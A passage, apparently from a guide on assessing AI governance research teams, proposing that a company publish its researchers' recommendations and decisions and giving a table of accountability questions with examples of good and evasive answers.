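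Anthropic could add a page on governance research to next year's report, listing the main recommendations its researchers made, the date of each, and what the company decided about each and why. METR's team at Anthropic could check the list against internal records and report whether anything important was missing.

### Questions to put to a team

A board can insist on seeing confidential memos and the dates of decisions. A funder can make such access a condition of a grant, and a journalist can ask for an official's name and call them. A team in its first year may be unable to name a decision its work changed, and should say so.

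| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision changed because of your work? | One decision, what the executive had planned before, and somebody outside the team who will confirm it | "We published 14 papers and gave 60 briefings." |
| What else could explain the change? | The likeliest rival explanation, and the evidence for and against it | "The new rule uses our wording." |
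| When did your advice arrive? | Dates showing that the decision was still open | "We were involved throughout." |
| What advice did the company reject? | A specific recommendation, who rejected it and what happened next | "Leadership has always been very supportive." |
| Who is worse off because of the change? | A group that bears a cost, and why the gain is worth it | "Everybody benefits." |
| What has the company lobbied for that your findings do not support? | An example, or the searchable list of positions the team checked | "That's a matter for the policy team." |
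| What result would convince you that this work isn't worth funding? | A measure and a date that the team chose in advance | "Impact takes time." |
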